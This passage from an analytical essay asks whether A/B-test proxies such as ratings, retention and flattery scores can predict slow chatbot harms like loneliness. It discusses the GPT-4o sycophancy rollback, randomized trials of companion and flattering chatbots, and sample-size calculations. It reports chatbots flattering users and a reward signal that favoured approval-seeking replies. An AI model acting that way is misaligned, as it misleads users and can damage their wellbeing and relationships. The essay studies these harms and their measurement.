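The effect reaches 15% of its final size after one week, 28% after two weeks, 75% after two months and 98% after six months. If every change followed this curve, a company could estimate the final effect by multiplying the two-week effect by 3.6. But if some changes took two months to reach half their final effect, only 15% of it would be visible after two weeks, and the same multiplier would predict little more than half of the final effect.

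Effects can also shrink. When Pinterest tested badges, the increase in daily users fell from 7% to 2.5%. Some effects outlast the change that caused them. Kohavi and colleagues describe a bug that gave some Bing users a very bad experience; three months later, that group still hadn't fully returned to its earlier behavior. A chatbot maker that reuses the same groups of people from one experiment to the next could mistake the lingering effect of an old change for the effect of a new one. Reassigning users at random for each experiment would prevent this.

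### Whether flattery belongs with clickbait

Reversals are concentrated in a few areas, which Sigerson and colleagues list as changes to the quality or relevance of content, games that push players to spend more, and some pricing tests. If flattery counts as a change in content quality, the general rule that early results point the right way is less reassuring.

Flattery resembles clickbait in that both get a good reaction in the moment and may look worse in hindsight. Many participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop had found that content with low quality scores tends to attract more engagement. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what the site allows, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them. A thumbs-up for a flattering reply could easily be a similarly poor sign of quality.

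The measures that misled companies in these experiments tracked how much people used the product. A flattery score is more like Bing's success rate, since it measures the quality of what the product delivers and doesn't depend on whether people come back. So the reversals are mainly evidence against using early ratings or return visits as safety proxies. They give some support to grading the replies directly, but they don't show that the grades would predict loneliness.

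The comparison with clickbait also fails when a harm leads people to use the product more. In the platform experiments, worse content eventually led people to use the product less, probably because it disappointed them, and the company could see this in its own data. People who find a flattering chatbot comforting may never be disappointed with it. They might see less of their friends, feel lonelier, and use the chatbot more as a result. The company would then never see a reversal in its usage data, however long the experiment ran.

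We don't know whether flattery has this effect, and trials of AI use provide better evidence on that than platform experiments can. But a company can't assume that the harm will eventually show up in its retention figures.

### What platforms counted as the long-term outcome

The Netflix tests that Chou and colleagues used were meant to increase engagement. Facebook's two experiments tracked activity, YouTube's tracked watch time and Bing's tracked visits. Google's advertising research was about how people respond to ads and how that affects revenue. These outcomes are sensible for a business to track, but researchers can't use an archive of them to tell whether a change made anyone lonelier.

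There are a few exceptions. Facebook withholds the changes it tests from one group of users to measure the combined effect of those changes. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis used the resulting long-running randomized experiment on advertising to study consumer welfare.

Cunningham and colleagues collected several cases in which a platform measured well-being directly. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to evaluate a new ranking meant to encourage "meaningful social interaction". It compared people who had the new ranking with a group it had kept off that ranking for six months and found no difference in general well-being. If the two groups were equally large, the standard error of the difference was about 0.006 SD, so the survey would probably have detected a difference of 0.02 SD.

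Instagram tried hiding the number of likes on posts. Reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but general well-being didn't change. In other experiments, large changes to ranking typically moved broad measures such as well-being and political polarization by less than 0.05 SD over six weeks.

These results show that platforms can measure the right kind of outcome in a long experiment, but there are only a handful of these studies, far fewer than an archive of 200. They also tested changes to which posts people see in social media feeds, and a change to a chatbot's tone may have a larger or smaller effect.

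Cunningham and colleagues warn against reading the null results as proof that platforms have no effect on well-being. One reason is that averages can hide concentrated harm, since an average change of 1% may come from a 10% change in a tenth of users. A video about dieting may be harmless to most viewers but bad for someone with an eating disorder.

One platform advised that "a narrow scope works". It had found that it could reduce teenagers' unwanted contact from strangers, but that improving well-being in general was quite difficult. A chatbot maker might similarly have more success with a specific question, such as how often people met friends in the past week, than with a broad loneliness scale. The narrower question would miss some of the harm, so the company would ideally use both.

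### Why loneliness has no short-run version ready to use

If the short-run version of an outcome is a good proxy for the long-run version, the company could use early loneliness to predict later loneliness. This would be better than relying on retention, but it would lose most of the advantages that make the approach work at Netflix.

Netflix records what its members do every day as part of running the service, so it has the early outcome for everyone. A chatbot maker needs a survey to measure its early outcome. Many people won't answer, and those who do may differ from the rest. If the new version of the chatbot also affects who answers, the comparison between the two groups is no longer fully randomized.

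Early loneliness is also a different quantity from later loneliness. A two-month average of viewing includes the first two weeks, but a loneliness survey in month six doesn't include the answers from week two. How well the early survey predicts the later one depends on how the harm develops. A new chatbot might keep people company at first and isolate them later, as they get out of the habit of calling friends. The early survey would then show the chatbot reducing loneliness when its later effect is to increase it.

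A slow effect is harder to measure early, even when the early result has the right sign. If loneliness followed the one-month curve above, only 28% of the final effect would be present after two weeks. A survey at that point would need about 13 times as many respondents to measure the effect with the same relative precision as a survey taken after it had fully developed.

Some slow harms would be harder still. Sigerson and colleagues say that the short-run version of an outcome can perform poorly when the outcome is a rare, one-time event, such as a travel booking. Mental health crises have the same problem. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI analyzed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. That would be 560,000 people across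 ChatGPT's whole user base, but only about seven in a test group of 10,000.

Early surveys are still worth collecting. The 0.8 correlation between true effects after two weeks and after six months, used in the earlier comparison of proxies, was invented for the example. Estimating the real correlation requires long experiments in which participants answer the same questions at both times.

### Retention can rise with dependence

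A company might hope to avoid surveys by treating retention as a sign that its product is good for people. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, made an argument of this kind to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. She said the company pays attention to whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

People often return to a product because it gives them good answers, and they may switch to a competitor if the answers are bad. But people also return to products they have come to depend on, and a record of daily visits looks the same in both cases.

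A bug in one Bing experiment produced very poor search results, and Kohavi and colleagues report that queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. People had to search again, and the ads looked more relevant next to bad results. The researchers concluded that Bing should judge changes mainly by sessions per user, since satisfied people come back more often. For a chatbot that people use for company, sessions per user is also ambiguous, because lonely people may come back more often too.

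Suppose a change can increase retention either by making the chatbot more useful or by making people depend on it, and only dependence makes them lonelier. If usefulness and dependence effects are unrelated across the archive, and usefulness accounts for three quarters of the variation in retention effects, then the R² between effects on retention and effects on loneliness is 0.25. The slope is positive, so the changes that increase retention most also tend to make people lonelier. A proxy that predicted retention perfectly would have the same slope, and a company that used it to choose changes would on average choose more harmful ones.

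The true proportions are unknown, and greater usefulness might also reduce loneliness, which could reverse the slope. The company can find out only by measuring retention and loneliness in the same experiments. Until it does, it can't tell from past retention results whether an increase in retention is good or bad for users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o more flattering to users shows what can happen when a company has good data on preferences and use but none on slow harms. OpenAI's and the Times's accounts of the episode agree on most points.

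OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For the April update, the company wanted to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

According to the Times, engineers made many versions and kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then tried these on some users in an A/B test, and a version known inside the company as HH won. Four employees told the Times that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. This is consistent with OpenAI's list of what the test tracked.

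The company's Model Behavior team also tried the candidate, in what the company calls a "vibe check", and thought HH felt off. The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged flattery during this testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, managers gave the favorable numbers more weight than a few people's impressions.

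OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was praising everything. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday the company had decided the model wasn't acceptable. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about a day.

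OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have made the model more flattering. The company believed that the changes had jointly weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User feedback probably amplified the shift, because it can favor agreeable replies, and memory sometimes made the problem worse. Any method that learns from individual changes could miss such an effect, because an archive could contain an accurate entry for each change and still contain no evidence that combining them would cause harm.

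OpenAI also used thumbs-up data to train the model and then tested it with the same kind of data. A model that has learned to earn approval will do well in a test of approval, whatever else it has learned. The good A/B result was therefore weaker evidence than it would have been if the ratings had not been used in training.

OpenAI's safety tests didn't cover what its product experiments left unmeasured. The tests that could block a launch focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. According to the Times, Anthropic had developed a test for flattery in 2022, but OpenAI was still developing one.

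When OpenAI withdrew HH, it went back to a March version called GG, which was also among "the last couple of" updates that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic. People used some of these versions for much longer than the few days that HH was available. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Without a comparison group, these cases can't show how many of the crises ChatGPT caused, or whether one version was worse than another.

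If OpenAI had entered HH in an archive before the launch, the entry would have shown that users preferred the new version and were more likely to return daily, but it would have had no data on loneliness or dependence. A longer test with the same measures might not have helped, because the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users and the A/B test had already shown that many others liked the new version.

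After the episode, OpenAI promised to improve its A/B tests and to block launches when proxy measurements or testers' judgment point to problems with a model's behavior, even if the A/B results look good. For GPT-5, it also measured flattery in live replies. This gave its online tests a possible safety proxy, but the company hasn't said in these documents how much a lower flattery score should reduce any slow harm.

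OpenAI was also still trying to increase use of ChatGPT. In October 2025, two months after the release of GPT-5, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

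## What trials of AI use have found about slow harms

OpenAI's product experiments didn't measure loneliness or dependence, but several groups of researchers have measured them in randomized trials lasting from a few days to four weeks. Some trials compare people who use AI with people who go without it. Others give everyone a chatbot and vary how it behaves.

Only trials that compare one chatbot behavior with another resemble a product change. Change 201 will replace one version of the chatbot with another, so users will still have a chatbot. Suppose AI makes people lonelier because they ask it questions they used to ask their friends. A version that flatters less may answer just as many questions and leave its users just as lonely. Trials that compare use with non-use are still worth running because they show whether AI affects loneliness at all, and roughly how much.

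### Using AI and going without it

Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give it up for $40 a week. They randomly assigned 306 to go without AI assistants for two weeks and 319 for one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 AI sites. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only about 3% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection.

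The 0.10 SD fall in loneliness has a 95% interval of roughly −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be almost twice as large or close to zero. The two-week group also met people in person more often (by 0.18 SD) and reported more social support (by 0.10 SD). Some wrote that they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI. The group's mood, broader well-being and time spent working didn't change detectably.

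Two weeks after the break ended, the two-week group was still 0.16 SD less lonely than the control group. The interval runs from about −0.30 to −0.03, which is too wide to tell whether the effect had grown. Some of the effect may also come from continued lower AI use rather than from the earlier break. These participants said they were still using AI less than the control group, but the usage records that some of them shared showed no significant difference.

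The main weakness is uneven dropout. In the two-week group, 86% completed the survey at the end of the break, compared with 74% of the control group. If the people who left one group were lonelier than those who left the other, the comparison is biased. The researchers reweighted the data to account for this and got similar results, but reweighting corrects only for differences they had measured. Participants also knew which group they were in, and those who expected the break to help them may have reported that it did.

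*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) reports a smaller trial, which assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. The trial found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. With about 90 people per group, the standard error is around 0.15 SD before any adjustment for starting scores, so the trial could easily have missed an effect as large as the one Zhao and colleagues found.

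Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it affected their relationships more, for better or worse. But the researchers didn't randomize how humanlike it seemed, and people who wanted company more tended to see it as more humanlike.

The two trials may also disagree because they studied different habits. Zhao and colleagues interrupted participants' existing routine, while Guingrich and Graziano gave people a new daily task. In the trial of giving up AI, loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but the drop was unrelated to how much time they spent on ChatGPT each day. A few weeks with a new chatbot might therefore reveal little about people who have relied on one for years.

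Trials that test for lost skill also compare people who use AI with people who don't. In one experiment from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 85 people had AI help with reading comprehension problems and 83 did not. The AI group then lost that help for the last three problems and solved 76% of them, while the control group solved 89%, a gap of about 0.4 SD. The AI group also skipped more problems. The effect is large, but it appeared as soon as the help stopped and may reflect a temporary loss of motivation, so it doesn't establish that people lose skills they already had.

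*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) used logic puzzles and found that people's performance with AI overstated how well they did later without it. A company that used success with the chatbot as a proxy for skill would overestimate its users' skill. Participants who had asked for help later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. However, participants chose whether to ask, and weaker solvers may have asked more often.

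### Comparing versions of a chatbot

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial closest to the invented chatbot maker's problem. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Participants given a chatbot were asked to discuss personal dilemmas with it in twelve sessions over three weeks. About 84% of them completed every session, and dropout did not differ significantly between groups.

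People who used the flattering version rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral version, a difference of 0.20 SD. They didn't spend less time with other people or feel significantly less understood by them. But they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. The researchers suggest that this comparison made their human relationships seem less satisfying. The comparison accounts for 41% of the difference in the researchers' statistical model, but they didn't randomize how understood people felt.

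This study is the best available evidence that flattery itself can cause a slow harm, but a product change would probably have a smaller effect. The researchers picked situations in which flattery could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. They also used a second step to remove any validating language from the neutral version's replies, which made the two versions differ more than most updates would. Satisfaction with social interactions is also different from loneliness, and the researchers had preregistered it as an exploratory measure rather than a main outcome.

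Kirk, Davidson and colleagues varied warmth instead in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They made five versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, ranging from cold and formal (−1) to acting eager for a relationship with the user (+1). They did this by steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity to shift its behavior by a chosen amount. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomized whether people discussed emotional topics or government policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Of the people who started, 91% finished, with no difference between groups.

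After four weeks, people with the warm versions had the same emotional health on average as people with the cold ones (a difference of 0.00 SD, with an interval of −0.05 to 0.05). Their social health, a score that combines loneliness and social connection, was 0.04 SD better (with an interval of −0.02 to 0.10). Neither result shows a clear effect, but the interval for social health makes it unlikely that warmth worsened the average score by more than about 0.02 SD in that time.

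Steering the model toward warmth also made it more sycophantic. On a standard test, its sycophancy score rose from 37% at a steering strength of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, a slightly wider range of strengths than the trial used. People with the warm versions therefore probably received much more flattery, yet they did not become detectably lonelier or less connected. This is evidence against using flattery to predict loneliness, at least over four weeks. But warmth and flattery changed together, so a benefit from one could have hidden a harm from the other.

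The topic of conversation mattered more. People who discussed emotional issues ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD lower than people who debated policy (interval −0.11 to −0.01). Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with people in a separate study who had talked to the AI only once. The policy group was better off than them, and the emotional group was about the same. This suggests that the policy debates helped and the emotional conversations had no effect, but people weren't randomized between the two studies.

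Fang and colleagues asked 981 participants to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The study varied the mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and the topic (personal, non-personal or freely chosen). At equal daily use, people with the neutral and engaging voices ended up less lonely than people who typed, by 0.04 and 0.03. If those figures are points on the four-point survey scale, they equal about 0.05 and 0.04 SD. Both voice groups also scored lower than the text group on emotional dependence.

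A company can't take these adjusted figures as the effect of launching a voice mode, because they hold daily use equal and a launch wouldn't. People with the engaging voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. Heavier users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable at the end of the month, even after allowing for their starting scores. If the extra use caused some of that, the total effect of adding a voice is less favorable than the adjusted figures, and could be harmful. But people who were becoming lonelier may equally have used the chatbot more, since the researchers didn't assign the amount of use beyond the daily minimum.

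In this trial, personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than freely chosen ones (by 0.03) but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot (by 0.06). *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports how preferences for discussing personal issues with a human or an AI changed in the same experiment. Among people assigned personal topics, the preference for talking to a human fell by 10.3% over the month, and the preference for talking to an AI rose by 11.6%. Neither changed much among people assigned non-personal topics. These are stated preferences, and people may not act on them.

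Loneliness also fell slightly across all the groups in Fang and colleagues' trial. Everyone in it used a chatbot, so the fall could be a benefit of AI or an effect of the season.

Several trials have tested personalization, which resembles the memory feature in the invented company's records. The most direct is *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), in which people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Depending on the group, the chatbot had a memory of earlier sessions, a profile of the user from a survey, or neither. About 10% of the 1,107 people who started dropped out, at similar rates in each group. The 992 people in the analysis felt closer to the chatbot as the days went by, but personalization had no detectable effect on how much closer they felt.

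Participants' comfort with asking other people for advice fell in the group without personalization and in the memory group, but not in the group whose chatbot had a survey profile. The researchers suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine and so is less of a substitute for friends. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and five days is a very short time in which to detect a slow harm.

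Kirk and colleagues found no effect of memory on emotional or social health over four weeks. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, found a benefit from personalization. They gave 2,302 British adults a single 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, and about 95% returned to answer more questions two to three weeks later. People whose chatbot knew their personal details had followed its advice more often (78% compared with 74%) and reported higher well-being than people whose chatbot didn't. But there was no lasting difference in well-being between people who received personal advice and a control group who chatted about their hobbies.

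The invented company's memory feature raised loneliness by 0.03 SD after six months. The real trials found no evidence of such a harm, but they were too short, and probably too small, to rule it out.

### What people liked and what happened later

Ratings would be a convenient safety proxy, since companies already collect them. The trials offer some evidence on whether they would work, because many recorded both how people reacted to a chatbot and how those people were doing later.

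In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o that either took their side or didn't. People who used the version that took their side rated its replies 9% higher in quality than the other group did, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. They also rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

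So the higher ratings came with an immediate harm. But part of the gap may come from the other version, because the researchers had told it to treat the user's behavior as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The experiment therefore compared praise with criticism, and a neutral chatbot would probably have fallen in between. It also measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologized.

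The longer trials allow four comparisons between early preference and later outcomes. The first comes from Ibrahim and colleagues, the next two from Kirk and colleagues, and the last from Fang and colleagues.

| Comparison | What people preferred | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering or neutral advice | Flattering: people felt better and more understood after each conversation | Satisfaction with social interactions 0.20 SD lower |
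| Warm or cold chatbot | Warm: 11 points out of 100 more engaging in the first session | No detectable effect on emotional or social health |
| Emotional or policy topics | Emotional: 2.6 points more engaging in the first session | Emotional health 0.06 SD lower |
| Engaging voice or text | Engaging voice: 42% more daily use | About 0.04 SD less lonely at equal use |

If a company had treated users' liking for an option as a sign of safety, it would have chosen the worse option in the comparisons of advice and of topics. Treating liking as a warning would also have been unreliable, because the warm chatbot did no detectable harm and the engaging voice may have helped. Four comparisons with different outcomes can't establish whether liking predicts safety, and users choose conversation topics more than companies do. Still, the comparisons give companies no good reason to rely on ratings as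 a proxy for safety.

How much people like a chatbot can also change over a few weeks. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people at first rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. They had gradually tired of the warm chatbots and liked the cold ones more than they had at first. A test that stopped after one conversation would have overestimated how engaging people would find the warm chatbot a month later.

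Attachment, by contrast, grew over the month. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt that their conversations were over. These ratings were 6 points higher with the warm versions and rose mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. About 23% of all participants came to like their chatbot less while missing it more, which the researchers regard as a possible sign of dependence. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more showed this pattern.

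That estimate depends on trends fitted to each person's few weekly ratings, and on a one-sided statistical test. Health didn't change, and attachment is not itself poor health. Attachment might be an early sign of harm that takes more than a month to appear, or people might forget the chatbot a week later.

People found a moderately warm chatbot (+0.5) most engaging and became most attached to it, while the warmest version put some of them off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about +0.3. A company starting from there could see ratings rise if it made its chatbot slightly warmer, but fall if it made the chatbot much warmer.

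The appeal of flattery lasted longer. Throughout the three weeks of Ibrahim and colleagues' study, people continued to rate the flattering version as more helpful and more understanding than the neutral one, and they felt increasingly understood by it. They also became nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. They were more likely to say it understood them best, but not that its advice was more useful.

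In this trial, people became less satisfied with their friends and family but continued to like the chatbot, which supports the earlier concern that harm from flattery may never show up in usage data.

### A year of Character.AI use

None of these trials ran for more than four weeks. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) covered a longer period in *Living with AI Companions*. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later.

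People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start, relied on them more for company or told them more about themselves tended to do the same a year later. Those who were more engaged in these ways a year later had lower well-being, even after allowing for their well-being at the start. Through this later engagement, each additional SD of early engagement was associated with well-being only 0.02 to 0.03 SD lower a year later. Early engagement had no other significant association with later well-being.

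The researchers think chatbots displace human contact. More engaged users spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. In the trial where participants gave up AI, they saw more of other people and became less lonely, which fits this explanation. The two studies have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes the explanation somewhat more credible.

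But nobody assigned people to use Character.AI, and because the follow-up questionnaire asked about chatbot use, time with other people and well-being at the same time, the survey can't establish which came first. Someone who lost a job or a partner during the year might have seen fewer people, felt worse and turned to a chatbot as a result. The survey therefore supports only the claim that heavier users are worse off.

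The loss of 63% of the participants makes even that claim less certain. Most of the loss occurred because about 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the website the researchers had used to recruit them. The people who returned weren't a random subset. The odds of returning were about 37% lower for each standard deviation of more intensive use at the start, and about 27% lower for each standard deviation of higher well-being. The study thus lost many of the heaviest users, whose experience matters most for studying a slow harm.

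Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for this with a method named after the economist James Heckman. They modeled each person's chance of returning, then added a term based on that chance to their models of well-being. The correction works best with a variable that affects whether people return but not their well-being. The natural candidate here is the number of tasks a person had completed on Prolific, which strongly predicted returning. The method can still fail if people left for reasons the first survey didn't capture, such as making new friends or becoming seriously unwell.

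A chatbot maker could still use the survey to decide what to measure. It seems sensible for a six-month experiment to measure time spent with other people as well as loneliness.

### Why the trials can't replace an archive

Estimating the covariance between effects on flattery and effects on loneliness requires trials that report both, and published trials rarely do. Ibrahim and colleagues varied flattery, and their main social finding concerns satisfaction rather than loneliness. Fang and colleagues measured loneliness but varied voice and topic. Kirk and colleagues' trial comes closest, but its flattery figures come from a separate test and its social health score combines loneliness with social connection.

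Results in SD units aren't directly comparable across these studies, because the studies calculate those units differently. Zhao and colleagues divide by the variation in participants' starting scores. Akbulut and colleagues divide by the variation left over after accounting for each person's usual level, which is much smaller. Akbulut and colleagues report a difference of 0.06 points in closeness between two of their groups as 0.08 SD. It would be about 0.04 SD if divided by the variation between people, which is about 1.7 points based on their standard errors. Combining published figures without correcting for this could double some effects and leave others unchanged.

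There are also far too few trials to validate a proxy. Suppose researchers extracted five comparable pairs of effects on flattery and loneliness, each measured without noise, and found a correlation of 0.71 (an R² of 0.5). By the usual approximation, the 95% interval would run from −0.47 to 0.98, so flattery could be an almost perfect proxy for loneliness or could point in the wrong direction.

Effect estimates from real trials are also noisy. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, one of the largest, the standard error of the effect on social health was about 0.03 SD. If true effects varied as little as in the flattery example, the reliability ratio would be only about 0.18.

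Counting each trial group as a separate change would produce more data points, but they wouldn't be independent. Ibrahim and colleagues' flattering and challenging versions share one neutral comparison group, so if that group happened to contain unusually satisfied people, both versions would look harmful. Kirk and colleagues' trial tested five strengths of a single change, warmth, in one model, so its results are weak evidence of how a memory feature or a new system prompt would behave.

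The researchers also chose versions that differed clearly from one another, while most product changes are subtle. They paid participants to talk to GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, often on set topics and for a few minutes a day, and companies have since released newer models. All the trials were much shorter than the six months covered by the invented company's records.

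## Whether effects on slow harms can be detected

Published trials are too few and too noisy to validate a safety proxy, so the chatbot maker would have to rely on its own archive of past experiments. Premise 2 requires true effects on loneliness to vary enough that the company can distinguish them from noise. Nobody has measured how much they vary, but we can calculate what the company would need under different assumptions.

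### How many users one experiment needs

Researchers often plan an experiment to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is as large as they expect. At the usual 5% level, a result is significant when the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out, or 2.8 in total. With n users in each group the standard error is √(2/n), so detecting an effect of d SD takes

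n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

| Effect on loneliness | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.1 SD | 1,600 |
| 0.01 SD | 160,000 |
| 0.001 SD | 16 million |

The invented company surveys 10,000 people in each group, so it can reliably detect effects of 0.04 SD or more.

A single change to a chatbot may well have a smaller effect than that. Zhao and colleagues found that loneliness fell by 0.10 SD when people gave up AI assistants altogether. Suppose, for illustration, that using AI adds 0.10 SD of loneliness, that flattery causes a fifth of this, and that change 201 removes a fifth of the flattery by cutting it from 10% of replies to 8%. The change would then reduce loneliness by 0.10 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.004 SD, and the company would need a million users in each group to detect it.

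The real effect could be larger. AI use probably has both good and bad effects on loneliness that partly cancel out, so one feature could do more harm than the whole product does on balance. Effects may also grow over six months. But even large differences between chatbots have had small effects. Kirk and colleagues' comparison of warm and cold chatbots was consistent with a difference in emotional health of at most about 0.05 SD after four weeks. Most updates make smaller changes than that, so I expect typical effects to be closer to 0.01 SD than to 0.1.

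Such small effects could still matter, because an average increase of 0.001 SD could mean a trivial change for everyone or a full SD for one user in a thousand and no change for the rest. According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, and one in a thousand of them is 900,000 people.

### What many weak experiments can detect together

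A company can learn how two effects vary together without detecting either effect in any single experiment. Bibaut and colleagues show that the noise-corrected estimate of the covariance converges on the true covariance as the number of experiments grows, even if every experiment stays small. The method's practical usefulness depends on how many experiments that takes.

The following calculation uses invented inputs. A company surveys 1,000 users in each group. True effects on loneliness have a standard deviation of 0.01 SD across product changes, the proxy's reliability ratio is 0.8, and the true R² is 0.6. The noise in the two measures is independent, as it should be when the company grades a fixed set of conversations.

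1. The noise variance of each loneliness estimate is 2/1,000 = 0.002, and the variance of the true effects is 0.01² = 0.0001.
2. The reliability ratio for loneliness is therefore 0.0001/0.0021, or about 0.048.
3. The R² between the estimated effects is 0.8 × 0.048 × 0.6, or about 0.023, which is a correlation of 0.15.
4. With K experiments, the standard error of a weak correlation is about 1/√K. For 80% power the correlation has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero, so K = 2.8²/0.023, or about 350.

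If the true effects spread by only 0.001 SD, the reliability ratio falls to 0.0005 and the company needs about 33,000 experiments. Larger surveys bring the number down:

| Spread of true effects | 1,000 users per group | 10,000 per group | 100,000 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 SD | 350 experiments | 50 | 20 |
| 0.003 SD | 3,700 | 390 | 54 |
| 0.001 SD | 33,000 | 3,400 | 350 |

The invented company has 200 experiments with 10,000 users per group. That is more than enough if the spread of effects is 0.01 SD, about half of what it needs if the spread is 0.003 SD, and far too little if the spread is 0.001 SD. The earlier flattery example assumed a spread of 0.014 SD, which may have been too high.

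Every option in the bottom row requires close to 70 million survey responses, because when noise dominates, dividing respondents among many small experiments or a few large ones hardly affects detection. Big platforms run tens of thousands of experiments a year, so they could conceivably test 33,000 changes, but they probably couldn't collect 70 million surveys after six months. A company can get more from each response by putting the same person in several experiments at once, as long as it assigns each change independently, but it would still need the same number of distinct changes.

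### Why a launch rule needs more than detection

An archive just large enough to detect a relation gives only a rough estimate of its strength. At 80% power, the standard error of the slope is more than a third of the slope. If each point of flattery really adds 0.005 SD of loneliness, the 95% interval would typically run from about 0.0015 to 0.0085. The company would know that less flattery goes with less loneliness, but its prediction for change 201 could be wrong by a factor of three.

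The launch rule also requires the variance of the true effects on loneliness, which determines how much risk remains after the prediction. In the example with 350 experiments, the variance of the estimated effects is 0.0021, of which 0.002 is noise and 0.0001 comes from the true effects. The company can measure the total only to within about 0.00016, which is more than the true effects contribute. In about a quarter of such archives, subtracting the noise would give a negative estimate of the true variance.

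To reduce this error to a fifth of the true variance, the company would need about 22,000 experiments with 1,000 users per group, 450 with 10,000, or 70 with 100,000. The first option requires 44 million responses and the second about 9 million. So for a launch rule, unlike for detection, a company should avoid dividing its respondents among too many small experiments.

Suppose the company's 200 experiments, with 10,000 users per group, show no more variation than noise would produce. The error in the variance is then about 0.00002, so the company could rule out a spread in effects of more than about 0.006 SD. With a tolerance of 0.01 SD and a 10% limit on risk, it could launch an average change without measuring flattery. This assumes that past changes had no effect on average and that no small group of changes was far worse than the rest. It also covers only average loneliness, which could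 hide harm to a few people.

### Adjusting for starting scores and other ways to gain power

Much of the noise in a loneliness survey comes from lasting differences between people. If the company also surveys everyone before the change, it can predict each person's later score from the earlier one and compare how far the two groups' scores differ from those predictions.

If the two scores have a correlation of ρ, the adjustment multiplies the noise variance by 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance, so the company needs about a fifth as many users. To detect an effect of 0.01 SD, it needs 30,000 users per group instead of 160,000. In the calculation with 1,000 users per group, the number of experiments falls from 350 to about 80 at a spread of 0.01 SD, and from 33,000 to about 6,400 at 0.001 SD. Technology companies already use such adjustments for business metrics. Deng,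 Xu and colleagues described the best-known version, CUPED, in 2013.

A correlation of 0.9 between starting and later scores may be too high for surveys six months apart. Zhao and colleagues' interval for loneliness after two weeks is about half as wide as a simple comparison of about 500 people would give. If adjusting for starting scores explains the whole difference, the correlation was about 0.85. People's circumstances change more in six months than in two weeks, which could lower the correlation further, and a correlation of 0.7 would only halve the required sample. New users also have no starting score from before they began using the chatbot.

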